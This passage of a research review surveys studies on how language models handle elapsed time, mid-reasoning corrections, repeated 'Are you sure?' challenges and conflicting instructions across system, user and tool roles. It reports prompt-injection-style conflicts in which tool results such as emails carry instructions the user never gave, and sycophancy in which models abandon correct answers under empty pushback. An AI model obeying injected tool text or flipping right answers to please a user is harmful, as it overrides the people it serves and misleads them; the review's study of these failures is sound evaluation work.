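A longer absence did not reduce the number of outdated replies. In the Forced condition, 18 of 93 replies were outdated after 30 days, and 30 of the matching 93 were outdated after 120 days. In the Natural condition, there was practically no difference between the two absences.

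The Relation note also does not always produce a fully correct reply. A keyword search found wording associated with completion in 102 of the 189 replies, which may mean the model assumed the check-up had taken place. The search counts cautious phrases too, so the true number of unfounded assumptions is lower. In the train example, the model would make this error if it asked the traveller how her trip to London went.

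These rates don't show how often real users get outdated advice. All the conversations were synthetic and in Chinese, with a single wording of the question and one profile for each type of event. The old plan to rest tonight is also unusually likely to mislead a model. Two language models judged the replies and agreed on 366 of 379 labels for outdated advice, but no person checked their judgments. The comparison between conditions is more reliable, because the history and the question stayed the same.

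### When is an old answer too old?

After a gap, the assistant can often look something up again. Whether it should do so depends on how quickly the information changes. A fare is probably still valid after three minutes but may not be after three days.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether assistants answer from an earlier lookup or call a tool for fresh data. Their dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations, each ending with a question that the assistant could answer either way. Its 76 scenarios range from airline baggage rules, which rarely change, to stock prices. The researchers made three versions of each conversation with different gaps before the last message. The gaps were typically three minutes, three days and three months for the baggage rules, and were three seconds, three minutes and three hours for stock prices.

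At least five people judged each version and chose between a new lookup and a direct answer. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 versions, out of 5,592, on which the judges had a clear preference. They then scored 18 models against these preferences:

normalized alignment rate = ½ × (share of "look again" cases in which the model called a tool + share of "answer directly" cases in which it did not)

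A model that always calls a tool scores 100% on one half and 0% on the other, so its alignment rate is 50%, the same as random guessing.

Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, which is unsurprising because the models lacked the fact they needed to decide. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored more than 65%. Most models called tools more often with timestamps, both when people wanted a tool call and when they wanted a direct answer. A better sense of time would have led to fewer calls in the second case. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were about the same. Cheng and colleagues suspect that models use the number of turns as a rough sign of how old the information is. This resembles the use of text length in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

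In the appointment test, Su and colleagues' models noted the date almost every time but often failed to act on it. Here, the Qwen3 models rarely mentioned time at all. They quoted a timestamp in fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts, and words about time appeared in at most 16%. The wording of the questions may partly explain the difference. The appointment question included "tonight", which draws attention to the date, while Cheng and colleagues had instructed the model that wrote their conversations to keep words such as "still" out of the last message. The Qwen3 models were also older and smaller, with at most 32 billion parameters.

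Simple remedies did little. Stating the elapsed time, as in "2 minutes passed", raised the alignment rate of a few models by one to four percentage points and did not help most. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer prompt with rules and examples clearly helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but few others. Training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues trained five open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters on pairs of preferred and rejected decisions, and all five improved greatly on 26 scenarios not used in training.

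A low alignment rate does not necessarily mean a high error rate. The formula gives an unnecessary lookup of a baggage rule, which wastes a moment, the same weight as a stale stock price, which can cost money. The human judges also saw all three gaps for a conversation together, which drew their attention to the time, whereas a model saw only one version. In the paper's description of the scoring, the cut-offs for the two groups do not match the paper's own scale, so it is unclear which group has 1,112 cases and which has 1,904. If only the description is wrong, the results stand, because the formula weights the groups equally regardless of their size.

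### Telling the model what the time means

A model's response to a deadline depends on how the prompt expresses it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes. The copies reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they learned the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when each message also showed the seconds remaining. They reached a deal even more often when a line told them to act with urgency but gave no number.

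The same model reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations when the limit was a number of turns, so it was able to negotiate. Asking the models to track the time themselves raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate from 2% to 36% but lowered GPT-5-mini's from 16% to 14%. A way of presenting time that helps one model may therefore not help another.

For simple cases, it is safer to have ordinary code compare the dates and give the model the result, as the Relation note did. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) recommend code for checks such as whether a deadline has passed or stored data has expired. Their experiment instead tested decisions that depend on both the elapsed time and the state of a task. They trained small additions to Qwen2.5-3B and compared two ways of supplying the time. The model made 99% of decisions correctly with a timestamp in the prompt, and 93%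 with a signal fed directly into its internal activations. When they replaced the signal with times from other cases, accuracy fell to 33% because the model relied on the wrong times.

### A correction in the middle of the reasoning

Many current models write long reasoning before they answer, and the user may notice a mistake in her request during that time. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, simulated this with mathematics and programming problems. They first let the model reason to the end, to find out how long its reasoning was. They then cut the reasoning off after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that length, inserted a message and let the model continue. The measure is accuracy for a given interruption at a given point:

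Aᵢ(X) = Pr[a′ = a* | X, i]

X is the share of its reasoning the model had completed when message i was inserted, a′ is its final answer and a* is the correct answer. If a model could use a correction equally well at any time, accuracy would be the same for every X.

Wu and colleagues created corrections by having GPT-5 alter details of existing problems and write updates that restored the originals. They checked every example by hand. One altered problem is to find the smallest perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 10 units and a third side of prime length. The answer is 22. The update changes the equal sides to 8 units, allows any whole number for the third side and changes the goal to finding the largest perimeter. The answer is then 31, so a model that ignores the update gives a recognizably wrong answer.

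Without further help, accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update arrived late. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, and tests with other open-weight models showed the same pattern. In the Qwen3 family, the 8B and 32B versions handled updates to easy problems, while the 1.7B version lost up to 75% of its accuracy.

Since the updated problems come from public benchmarks, a model might remember the answer instead of working it out. Wu and colleagues checked this by giving the models the altered problems without the update. The models almost never produced the original answers, so they were evidently solving the problems they were given. The update may still help a model remember the answer, because it restores the original wording or numbers. If so, models would adapt to unfamiliar corrections even less well than these results suggest.

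### Reasoning leakage, panic and self-doubt

Besides corrections, Wu and colleagues tested an order to stop reasoning and answer at once, and a request to hurry. They name a typical failure for each of these three interruptions, and the names describe patterns in the text, not feelings.

In reasoning leakage, a model told to stop reasoning closes its reasoning section but continues to reason inside the answer, which can become up to ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, the extra reasoning often appears as code comments. Qwen3-1.7B sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. When asked for a person's age, it answered 12, then explained the calculation and arrived at the correct answer, 24. Leakage defeats the purpose of interrupting a model to get a quick reply. A tester who counts only the words written before the answer will also underestimate how much the model reasoned.

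Wu and colleagues use "panic" to describe a model that is asked to hurry and then ends its reasoning after using less than 1% of the space it has left. On hard problems, panic reduced accuracy by up to 30%. In one example, GPT-OSS had correctly worked out that 115 of 210 possible lottery draws win a prize, which makes the chance of the grand prize, given any prize, 1 in 115. After the request to hurry, the model repeated the right figures but wrote 1 in 105.

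Panic was more common when the request came early in the reasoning. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B panicked in about 30% of cases when the request came after 30% of the reasoning, and in about 5% when it came after 90%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B had a higher panic rate than the 20B version, 53% compared with 31%. The 1% threshold is arbitrary, but the rates on AIME hardly changed with thresholds between 0.5% and 2%, and human labels agreed with the 1% threshold in 90% of 50 sampled cases.

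The main failure after a late correction is self-doubt, in which the model reads the update, doubts it because it conflicts with the original problem, and returns to its earlier reasoning. This happened even though the initial instructions said that updates might come. Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the errors after an update to self-doubt, based on interrupting models 30% of the way through their reasoning. That figure does not apply to every model, since GPT-OSS showed very little self-doubt. GPT-5 classified the errors, and it agreed with human labels in 88% of 50 sampled cases.

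In the main experiment, the update appeared between two tags in the middle of the model's own reasoning, with no new user message. This gives a model some reason to doubt the update when it contradicts the user's request.

### A short guiding prompt

Wu and colleagues found a simple remedy that supports this explanation. Before the update, they inserted a sentence in the model's voice saying that the user had sent an update. After the update, they added "I have verified that the update is provided by the user" and a statement that the reasoning now had to change. The added text removed the loss on two sets of easier mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500, but only reduced it on AIME and the programming problems. Qwen3 remained fragile at programming. A paraphrase of the added text worked about as well.

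The researchers also tried sending the correction as a user message, which is closer to what happens in a chat. The results were slightly worse than with the guiding text but better than with the bare update. Part of the drop of up to 60% therefore comes from how they inserted the correction, and a well-designed product might see a smaller drop.

Guiding text that claims the model has verified the source could make the model just as likely to accept a mistaken or malicious insertion. This risk is untested. Every update in the main experiments was true and useful, so a model that accepted everything would have done well. A fuller test would mix true corrections with false ones and check whether the model can tell them apart.

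The model can instead start again with the corrected problem, which avoids the old reasoning altogether but takes more computation. If the correction comes after 90% of the reasoning, a restart brings the total to about 190% of the normal amount. With the guiding text, GPT-OSS never used more than 110% on programming problems, and its accuracy there was about the same wherever the interruption came, so continuing is clearly the better choice in that case. On AIME, where accuracy still fell after late updates, a restart may be worth the extra computation.

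### Why closed models need a different test

The method requires reading the model's reasoning as the model produces it and inserting text at a chosen point. Public interfaces to closed models do not allow this, so Wu and colleagues could not run the same test on those models. Instead, they switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's built-in reasoning and told it to reason in its visible answer, where they could interrupt it. Leakage, panic and self-doubt all appeared, but the model performed far below its normal level in this mode, and Wu and colleagues warn against treating the result as an evaluation of its native reasoning.

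The evidence on mid-reasoning corrections comes mainly from open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters, and from problems with a single correct answer. Each test contained only one interruption. Two corrections in a row, such as a user changing the day of travel and then, a minute later, the station, might cause more trouble than either alone, but none of the experiments included this case.

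## What happens when the same question is repeated?

Unlike a late correction, a repeated question gives the model no new information, so a right first answer should stand. In practice, the effect depends on the form the repetition takes:

- Duplication: the same text appears twice in one message, before the model has answered.
- Re-asking: the user sends the question again in a later turn, when the model's first answer is already in the history.
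- An empty challenge: the user writes "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" without giving a reason, and the model has to answer again.

### Why duplicating a prompt can help

When processing each token, most chat models can use earlier tokens but not later ones. If a message lists the answer options before the question, the model has to process the options without using the question. When the whole message appears twice, the second copy of the options comes after the first copy of the question, so the model can use the question when processing that second copy.

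Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested the effect of sending the prompt twice on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. When they told the models not to reason first, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and task, and never significantly reduced it. The gain was largest on tasks they designed to show the benefit. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50, for example, rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the gain does not come from length.

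When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt helped in only five of 28 combinations and hurt in one. Leviathan and colleagues expected this because a model's reasoning often starts by restating the request, which has much the same effect as a second copy. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found no gain or loss from repeating only the question within a prompt, possibly because the rest of the prompt, such as a passage containing the answer, still appears only once.

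These gains are compatible with the losses that other researchers find after a user challenges the model's answer. The model reads both copies of a duplicated prompt before it answers, so it has no earlier answer to abandon and no sign that the user is dissatisfied.

### Asking again without a challenge

Repeating a question seems to do little harm to accuracy by itself. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 multiple-choice maths problems, repeating each one nine times in the same conversation. Accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points across turns. When the researchers instead wrote "Think again" after each answer, on a larger set of similar problems, accuracy fell from 40.7% to 30.1%. They conclude that the pressure in the follow-up causes most of the loss. The comparison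 covers only one, older model.

Some newer models change their answers when a user just asks again. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, in eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They gave each model a question, its own earlier answer, a one-line challenge and a request to answer again. A control left out the challenge. On the longer calculations, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in the control. Without the control, a tester would attribute these changes to the challenge.

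On the whole, though, an answer already in the history makes the model more likely to repeat it. On moral questions, the models changed their answers in the control much less often than if they had answered afresh. Asking twice in one conversation is therefore a poor way to get a second opinion. Asking in a new conversation gives a better idea of how settled the answer is, although identical prompts can also produce different answers.

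### A single empty challenge

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) introduced the basic test, the FlipFlop experiment. The model chooses from a fixed set of answers, the user challenges its choice, and the model confirms or changes it. If that reply is unclear, the user asks for a final answer. Ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. The drop depended on the wording of the challenge, with accuracy falling by 8 points after "Are you sure?" and by 23 after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

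All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, but they still became less accurate. GPT-4 changed about 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. It started with about 88% right, so in 100 questions it lost roughly nine right answers and could gain at most three or four. Some of its changed answers were probably still wrong, since several tasks had more than two options.

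In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) repeated the test on newer models with 200 maths and reasoning questions. They applied two challenges separately to the same first answers.

| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (2 lost, 7 gained) | 166 (14 lost, 11 gained) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (72 lost, 6 gained) | 114 (30 lost, 11 gained) |
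| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (9 lost, 10 gained) | 49 (93 lost, 11 gained) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (6 lost, 12 gained) | 77 (14 lost, 18 gained) |

GPT-5.2 lost half its accuracy after the mild question but much less after the blunt contradiction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost more after the contradiction. The test had no neutral follow-up, so some of these changes might have happened even if the user had only repeated the question.

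Huang and Zhang found the same dependence on wording with a control and far more data. They had models judge 240 short moral stories as wrong or acceptable, then challenged the answers. Some challenges stated the opposite verdict, and others only disputed the answer. How much one type of challenge shifted a model's verdicts barely predicted how much the other type did. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed answers by 38 points, but a mild dispute raised it by only 5. The increases for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 13 and 22 points. Neither type shifted Claude Opus 5's verdicts. Most of the models ran without reasoning, so these results may not hold when they reason first.

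### Repeated challenges and long-run accuracy

A dissatisfied user may challenge an answer more than once. In their main experiment, He and colleagues asked a question and then sent "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times in a row. They mainly tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-nano, which had to answer with a single letter and so could not write out any reasoning.

They describe the results with a Markov chain, a mathematical model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. Here an answer has two states, right and wrong. Let a be the chance that a right answer becomes wrong at the next turn, and b the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. Accuracy then changes from one turn to the next as follows:

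next accuracy = (1 − a) × accuracy + b × (1 − accuracy)

The first term counts the right answers that the model keeps, and the second counts the wrong answers that it corrects. Accuracy stops changing when losses and gains are equal:

a × accuracy = b × (1 − accuracy)

Solving this for accuracy gives the long-run accuracy:

long-run accuracy = b ÷ (a + b)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and each challenge makes it abandon 10% of its right answers (a = 0.10) and correct 20% of its wrong ones (b = 0.20). After one challenge, it keeps 72 right answers and corrects 4 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 76%. After a second, it keeps 68.4 of those 76 and corrects 4.8 of the other 24, so accuracy falls to 73.2%. Accuracy continues to fall towards 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 66.7%, and each challenge closes 30% of the remaining gap.

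Accuracy falls from 80% even though a wrong answer is twice as likely to change as a right one, because the model starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. Accuracy would stay at 80% only if b, the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, were four times a, the chance that a right answer becomes wrong. Long-run accuracy doesn't depend on starting accuracy, so a model that began at 50% with the same a and b would rise to 66.7%.

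The table shows the results on MathQA, the set of maths problems used in the main experiment.

| Model | Follow-up | First answer | Lowest in ten turns | Projected long-run accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | "Think again" | 40.7% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | "Are you sure?" | 41.4% | 36.4% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | "You are wrong" | 41.0% | 29.1% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | "Think again" | 30.3% | 24.6% | 25.9% |
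| GPT-4.1-nano | "Are you sure?" | 31.6% | 26.8% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | "You are wrong" | 31.5% | 19.1% | 21.8% |

The problems have five answer options, so random guessing would score 20%. After repeated contradiction, GPT-4.1-nano was doing no better than that.

A model that starts below chance can also appear to improve when its accuracy drifts towards chance. On HLE, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% and gained roughly two percentage points over the turns. A model that picks one of five options at random every time has a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, so its long-run accuracy is 20%. He and colleagues make a similar comparison and suggest that random switching may explain the rise.

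Another test added a reworded version of the question to each challenge, over five further turns. This reduced Gemini 1.5 Flash's average projected loss from 12 points to 4, perhaps because it directed the model back to the problem. But Claude 3.5 Haiku, which could write out its reasoning, still fell from 80.4% to 50.0% when the rewording followed "You are wrong". GPT-4o, on a different set of questions, fell from 89.5% to 84.1%.

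### Do the chances stay constant?

The formula for long-run accuracy assumes that a and b are the same at every turn and for every question. He and colleagues estimated both from 80% of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the rest. For "Think again", the prediction for turn ten was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and by 3.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The Gemini error is more than a third of that model's total drop in accuracy, though they call the match close.

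Differences between questions can make a projection misleading even when its first prediction is exactly right. In the worked example, suppose that 60 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones never change, and that each of the other 30 answers has a 40% chance of switching at every turn. After the first challenge, 8 right answers have become wrong and 4 wrong ones have become right, so a is 0.10, b is 0.20 and accuracy is 76%, exactly as before. After the second challenge, accuracy is 75.2%, compared with a projected 73.2%. It eventually settles at 75%, compared with a projected 66.7%, because the 30 changeable answers soon split evenly between right and wrong while the other 70 stay the same.

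Before challenging a model, Huang and Zhang asked it each moral question 21 times to see how often its answers varied. The effect of a challenge was 37 to 40 points larger on questions where at least four of the 21 answers disagreed with the majority than on questions where all 21 agreed. Using a single a and b for all questions is therefore unrealistic, at least for the models and questions in their study.

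It is less clear whether the chances change from turn to turn. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) also treats them as constant and reports an empirical check that supports this, but it studies models that revise their own answers over several rounds, which may differ from responding to a dissatisfied user. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) avoids the assumption by estimating the risk of a first wrong answer separately at each turn, using 36,951 turns from nine models. But it stops following each conversation at the first error, so it cannot show how often a model later returns to the right answer.

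Even if a and b are constant, accuracy may take far more turns than were tested to approach its long-run value. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 5 points over nine "Are you sure?" challenges, but its projected long-run loss is 15.6 points, and it would take more than 60 challenges to come within a point of that. Accuracy after three or five challenges is more relevant to ordinary users, and testers can measure it directly. If they also report a and b for each turn, readers can judge whether the projection is reasonable.

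### Keeping a position for five turns

Accuracy cannot measure stability on questions that have no agreed answer. Hong, Byun and colleagues therefore built SYCON-Bench (*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, 2025), which tests whether a model keeps to an expected position over five turns. In its debate section, the researchers tell the model to defend an assigned position on one of 100 debatable questions. The user then sends the same message four times, disagreeing without offering an argument. The other two sections, on stereotypes and false assumptions, vary the user's messages and add anecdotes or supposed evidence, so they test more than repetition.

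GPT-4o judges each reply, and two measures summarize the conversation:

- Turn of flip is the average point at which the model first departs from the expected position. The published scores run from below 1 to almost 5, so they appear to count the turns a model held out, with 5 meaning that it never gave way.
- Number of flips is the average number of times the model's position changes from one turn to the next.

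If a model keeps its position for two turns and then agrees with the user until the end, its turn of flip is 2 and it has one flip. If it instead returns to its position in the fourth turn and agrees with the user again in the fifth, its turn of flip is still 2, but it has three flips.

In the debates, Qwen2.5-7B held its position for 0.83 turns on average and changed it 2.63 times. The 72B version held its position for 4.90 turns and almost never changed it. GPT-4o lasted 4.67 turns and o3-mini 4.97. Prompting Qwen2.5-7B to reason as a person called Andrew raised its average from 0.83 to 4.02 turns, so a small model's result can depend heavily on the prompt.

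These scores look much better than the losses after "You are wrong", but the debate models had explicit instructions to defend a position. A high score may therefore show that a model follows instructions well, not that it would defend a correct answer unprompted. *FIGS* (2026) also objects that the user never gives a valid reason to change, so the benchmark cannot distinguish justified firmness from a refusal to listen. *SPINE* (2026) extends the pressure to as many as 25 turns and writes each challenge in response to the model's last reply. This is closer to a real argument but no longer isolates the effect of repetition.

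### When changing the answer is right

The flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes, can make a model that never corrects its errors look reliable. Suppose three models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and are then challenged on every answer. The first corrects ten wrong answers and keeps all its right ones, so it ends with 90 correct. The second changes ten right answers to wrong ones and corrects none, so it ends with 70. Both have a flip rate of 10%. The third never changes an answer, so it has the lowest flip rate but keeps all 20 of its errors.

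Saadat and Nemzer count lost and corrected answers separately, but their overall score gives one point for each. The score therefore equals the average of the accuracies before and after the challenge, and does not measure how well a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

If the traveller asks "Are you sure?" about the 07:30, the assistant should check the times and prices and recommend the same train. If it had wrongly recommended the 08:30, the check should lead it to change its answer. It should also change its answer if she adds a relevant fact, such as a cancellation. It should consider plausible arguments too, but they can be wrong. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models' correct answers with such arguments and found that the models abandoned those answers more often on moral disputes and professional law than on mathematics.

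"Are you sure?" may be evidence that an answer is wrong, because people are more likely to question an answer that looks wrong. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right, and that users challenge half of the wrong answers but only a tenth of the right ones. A challenged answer then has a 56% chance of being wrong. Even so, the model should check its answer before switching. If there are four other options and all are equally likely, each has only a 14% chance of being right, compared with 44% for the original answer. In most of these experiments, the challenge is not evidence of an error, because the user challenges right and wrong answers alike.

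To test whether models check their answers, Huang and Zhang gave six models arithmetic problems with known answers and looked for written calculations in the second reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies when unchallenged, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six politely worded challenges. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with calculations ended with the right answer, and the model changed wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without any visible calculation, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it changed right answers more often than wrong ones.

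A model can also be less likely to correct a wrong answer when the conversation includes the working behind it. On 21 problems, Huang and Zhang replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer with a full calculation that contained an error. When the user disputed the result, the model was less likely to abandon it than when the history contained only the wrong value and conclusion. With the full calculation, it still corrected the error in 57% of replies to one challenge and 38% of replies to the other.

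## What happens when instructions contradict each other?

A challenge such as "Are you sure?" gives the model no new instruction to follow. A contradictory instruction does, and the right reply depends on who gave the two instructions and whether the later one was meant to replace the earlier. The train example could produce three kinds of conflict:

- Different authority: the company that runs the assistant allows it to recommend only refundable tickets, and the traveller asks for the cheapest ticket of any kind. The company's instruction wins.
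- Replacement: the traveller says she must arrive before 11:00, and later says that the afternoon will do. Her later instruction wins.
- Deadlock: she must arrive before 11:00 and cannot leave before nine, and she withdraws neither condition. The assistant should point out the clash.

A model that always obeyed the newest message would handle the replacement correctly, but it would break the company's rule and, in the deadlock, drop the deadline without saying so. A model can therefore pass a test with only one kind of conflict by applying the same habit every time, without judging which instruction should apply.

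### The instruction hierarchy

Chat models receive text under different roles. The system message contains the model provider's general rules, the user message contains the request, and a tool message contains whatever a search engine or another program returned. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool messages. OpenAI later added a role between system and user, called developer, for the company building the application.

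Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of role i. The model goes through the roles from highest to lowest and narrows the set:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply belongs to both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranking one. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no reply satisfies both, so the model should refuse.

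The formula does not help with conflicts within a single role. If two of the user's instructions contradict each other, no reply can satisfy both, and the formula would discard everything the user asked for. Cases where a later instruction replaces an earlier one, and cases where neither takes priority, need other rules.

### How consistently do models follow it?

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six leading models of the time and found that they prioritised instructions inconsistently, even in simple conflicts over formatting. Putting one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message did not reliably determine which one the models followed. The models tended to favour certain types of constraint regardless of which message contained them.

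*IH-Benchmark*, by McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security company HiddenLayer, tested newer models on a larger scale, with 32 model configurations and 2,323 conflicts. In some conflicts, the user asked for something the system message ruled out. In others, a tool result, such as an email or a web page, contained an instruction the user had not given. The table shows how often selected models followed the higher-ranking instruction.

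| Model | System against user | User against tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The models averaged over 96% on tasks without a conflict, so they could nearly always do the tasks. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes an even closer comparison, between a clean run and a perturbed run of each task.

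Compliance also depended on the content of the conflicting instruction. The models resisted in 94.0% of cases when a tool result contained an instruction to close other customers' support tickets, but in only 45.9% when the instruction was to reply in a different language.

Strengthening the system message with clauses such as an order to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. When the system message also prescribed a particular refusal, the average was only 85.0%. Replies that kept the rule but left out the prescribed refusal now failed too, so the lower average doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often. McCauley and colleagues accept a refusal wherever it satisfies a prohibition, so part of a high score may come from models that refuse and do nothing else.

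### Rank, position and label

A system message usually comes before any user message, has a separate role and reads like a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these features by keeping the wording of each instruction fixed and changing only how it reached the model. They tested 14 open-weight models, 12 of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 26 settings.

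In one scenario, five sources each specify a different capitalization style for the field names in a data file. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B followed the tool result, even though tool results rank last in the hierarchy.

When the operator's instruction in the system message contradicted a later one from the user, a tool or a saved note, Qwen 3 models followed the operator in only 6% to 17% of conflicts, and Qwen 3.5 models in 12% to 42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to rank instructions by role, followed the operator in 63% and 76%. These figures exclude replies that followed none of the conflicting instructions. Including replies that took no action lowers the smaller gpt-oss model's figure from 63% to 35%.

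The system role was sometimes a disadvantage. In tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file, models were less likely to follow the operator's instruction over a conflicting one when the operator's instruction was in the system message than when it was labelled text at the start of a user message. The gap appeared in all 26 settings and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The role may not be the only cause, because the chat formats put the tool descriptions in the same message as the operator's instruction.

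When two messages conflicted and neither came from the operator, Qwen 3 models followed the later one in 69% to 89% of cases. This is useful when a user changes her mind, but it also lets a tool result override her request.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) likewise found no common behaviour across eight models. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and in others the role made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its internal activations contained a signal that predicted which instruction it would follow. Adjusting that signal raised the share of conflicts in which the model followed the system message from 13% to 53%. The adjustment was tested on one model and four conflicts, so the result is only early evidence that changing a model's activations can correct how it ranks instructions.

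### Training for the hierarchy

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on instruction conflicts that a second model kept rewriting to make them harder. The trained model's average score on 16 tests of the instruction hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages did not improve.

A model can succeed in this kind of training by learning a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password appears. To prevent this, the researchers added harmless requests that looked forbidden, including one in which the system message says the password is not confidential. Refusing these requests counted as a failure. The score on such requests rose from 0.79 to 1.00, and on a similar set from another benchmark it barely changed (0.91 to 0.90).

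OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 99.99% on the company's own hierarchy tests. The score measures resistance to attacks by an automated adversary, an approach OpenAI also uses to train the model. Older models were much less resistant, and all four in Golsefid's study eventually broke down under conflicting instructions. OpenAI's result shows that a developer can make deliberate overrides very rare on its own tests. It is weaker evidence about accidental conflicts, and it doesn't cover users who contradict themselves.

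### A user who changes her mind

When both instructions come from the same user, the model has to work out which one is still in effect. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested this with 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and tool calls. They split each task into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several turns. Each task appeared in four versions:

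- Original: the user reveals the task and nothing else happens.
- Neutral: the user also asks two questions about one requirement but doesn't change it.
- Revised: the user proposes changing that requirement and then accepts the change.
- Retained: the user makes the same proposal and then rejects it.

In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound. The user suggests two bags instead. If she accepts the change, the right answer is $150. If she rejects it, the answer is still $300, as in the Original and Neutral versions.

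As a control, the researchers also gave each complete task to the models in a single message. The eight models included GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and several smaller open-weight models. The table shows their average accuracy as a percentage.

| Version | Maths | Code | Database | Tool calls | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 93.6 | 86.9 | 91.5 | 94.8 | 91.7 |
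| Original | 64.1 | 74.8 | 38.7 | 45.6 | 55.4 |
| Neutral | 62.0 | 62.8 | 38.7 | 41.5 | 51.0 |
| Revised | 57.3 | 64.8 | 36.7 | 41.8 | 49.9 |
| Retained | 53.0 | 65.0 | 31.8 | 40.9 | 47.4 |

Most of the loss came from spreading the task over several turns, which lowered accuracy by 36.30 points. The two neutral questions lowered it by another 4.43 points. Compared with the Original version, an accepted change of mind lowered accuracy by 5.55 points and a rejected one by 8.06. The Neutral version is the fairer baseline because its questions add just as many user messages. Compared with it, an accepted change lowered accuracy by 1.12 points and a rejected one by 3.63.

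The 1.12 points correspond to about 37 of 3,312 answers. Accuracy on the revised tasks was also 0.88 points lower even when a single message stated them directly, so those tasks were slightly harder. On average, there is little evidence that an accepted change does more harm than any other extra conversation. Greater difficulty cannot explain the 3.63 points for a rejected change, because the task and its right answer are the same as in the Original version.

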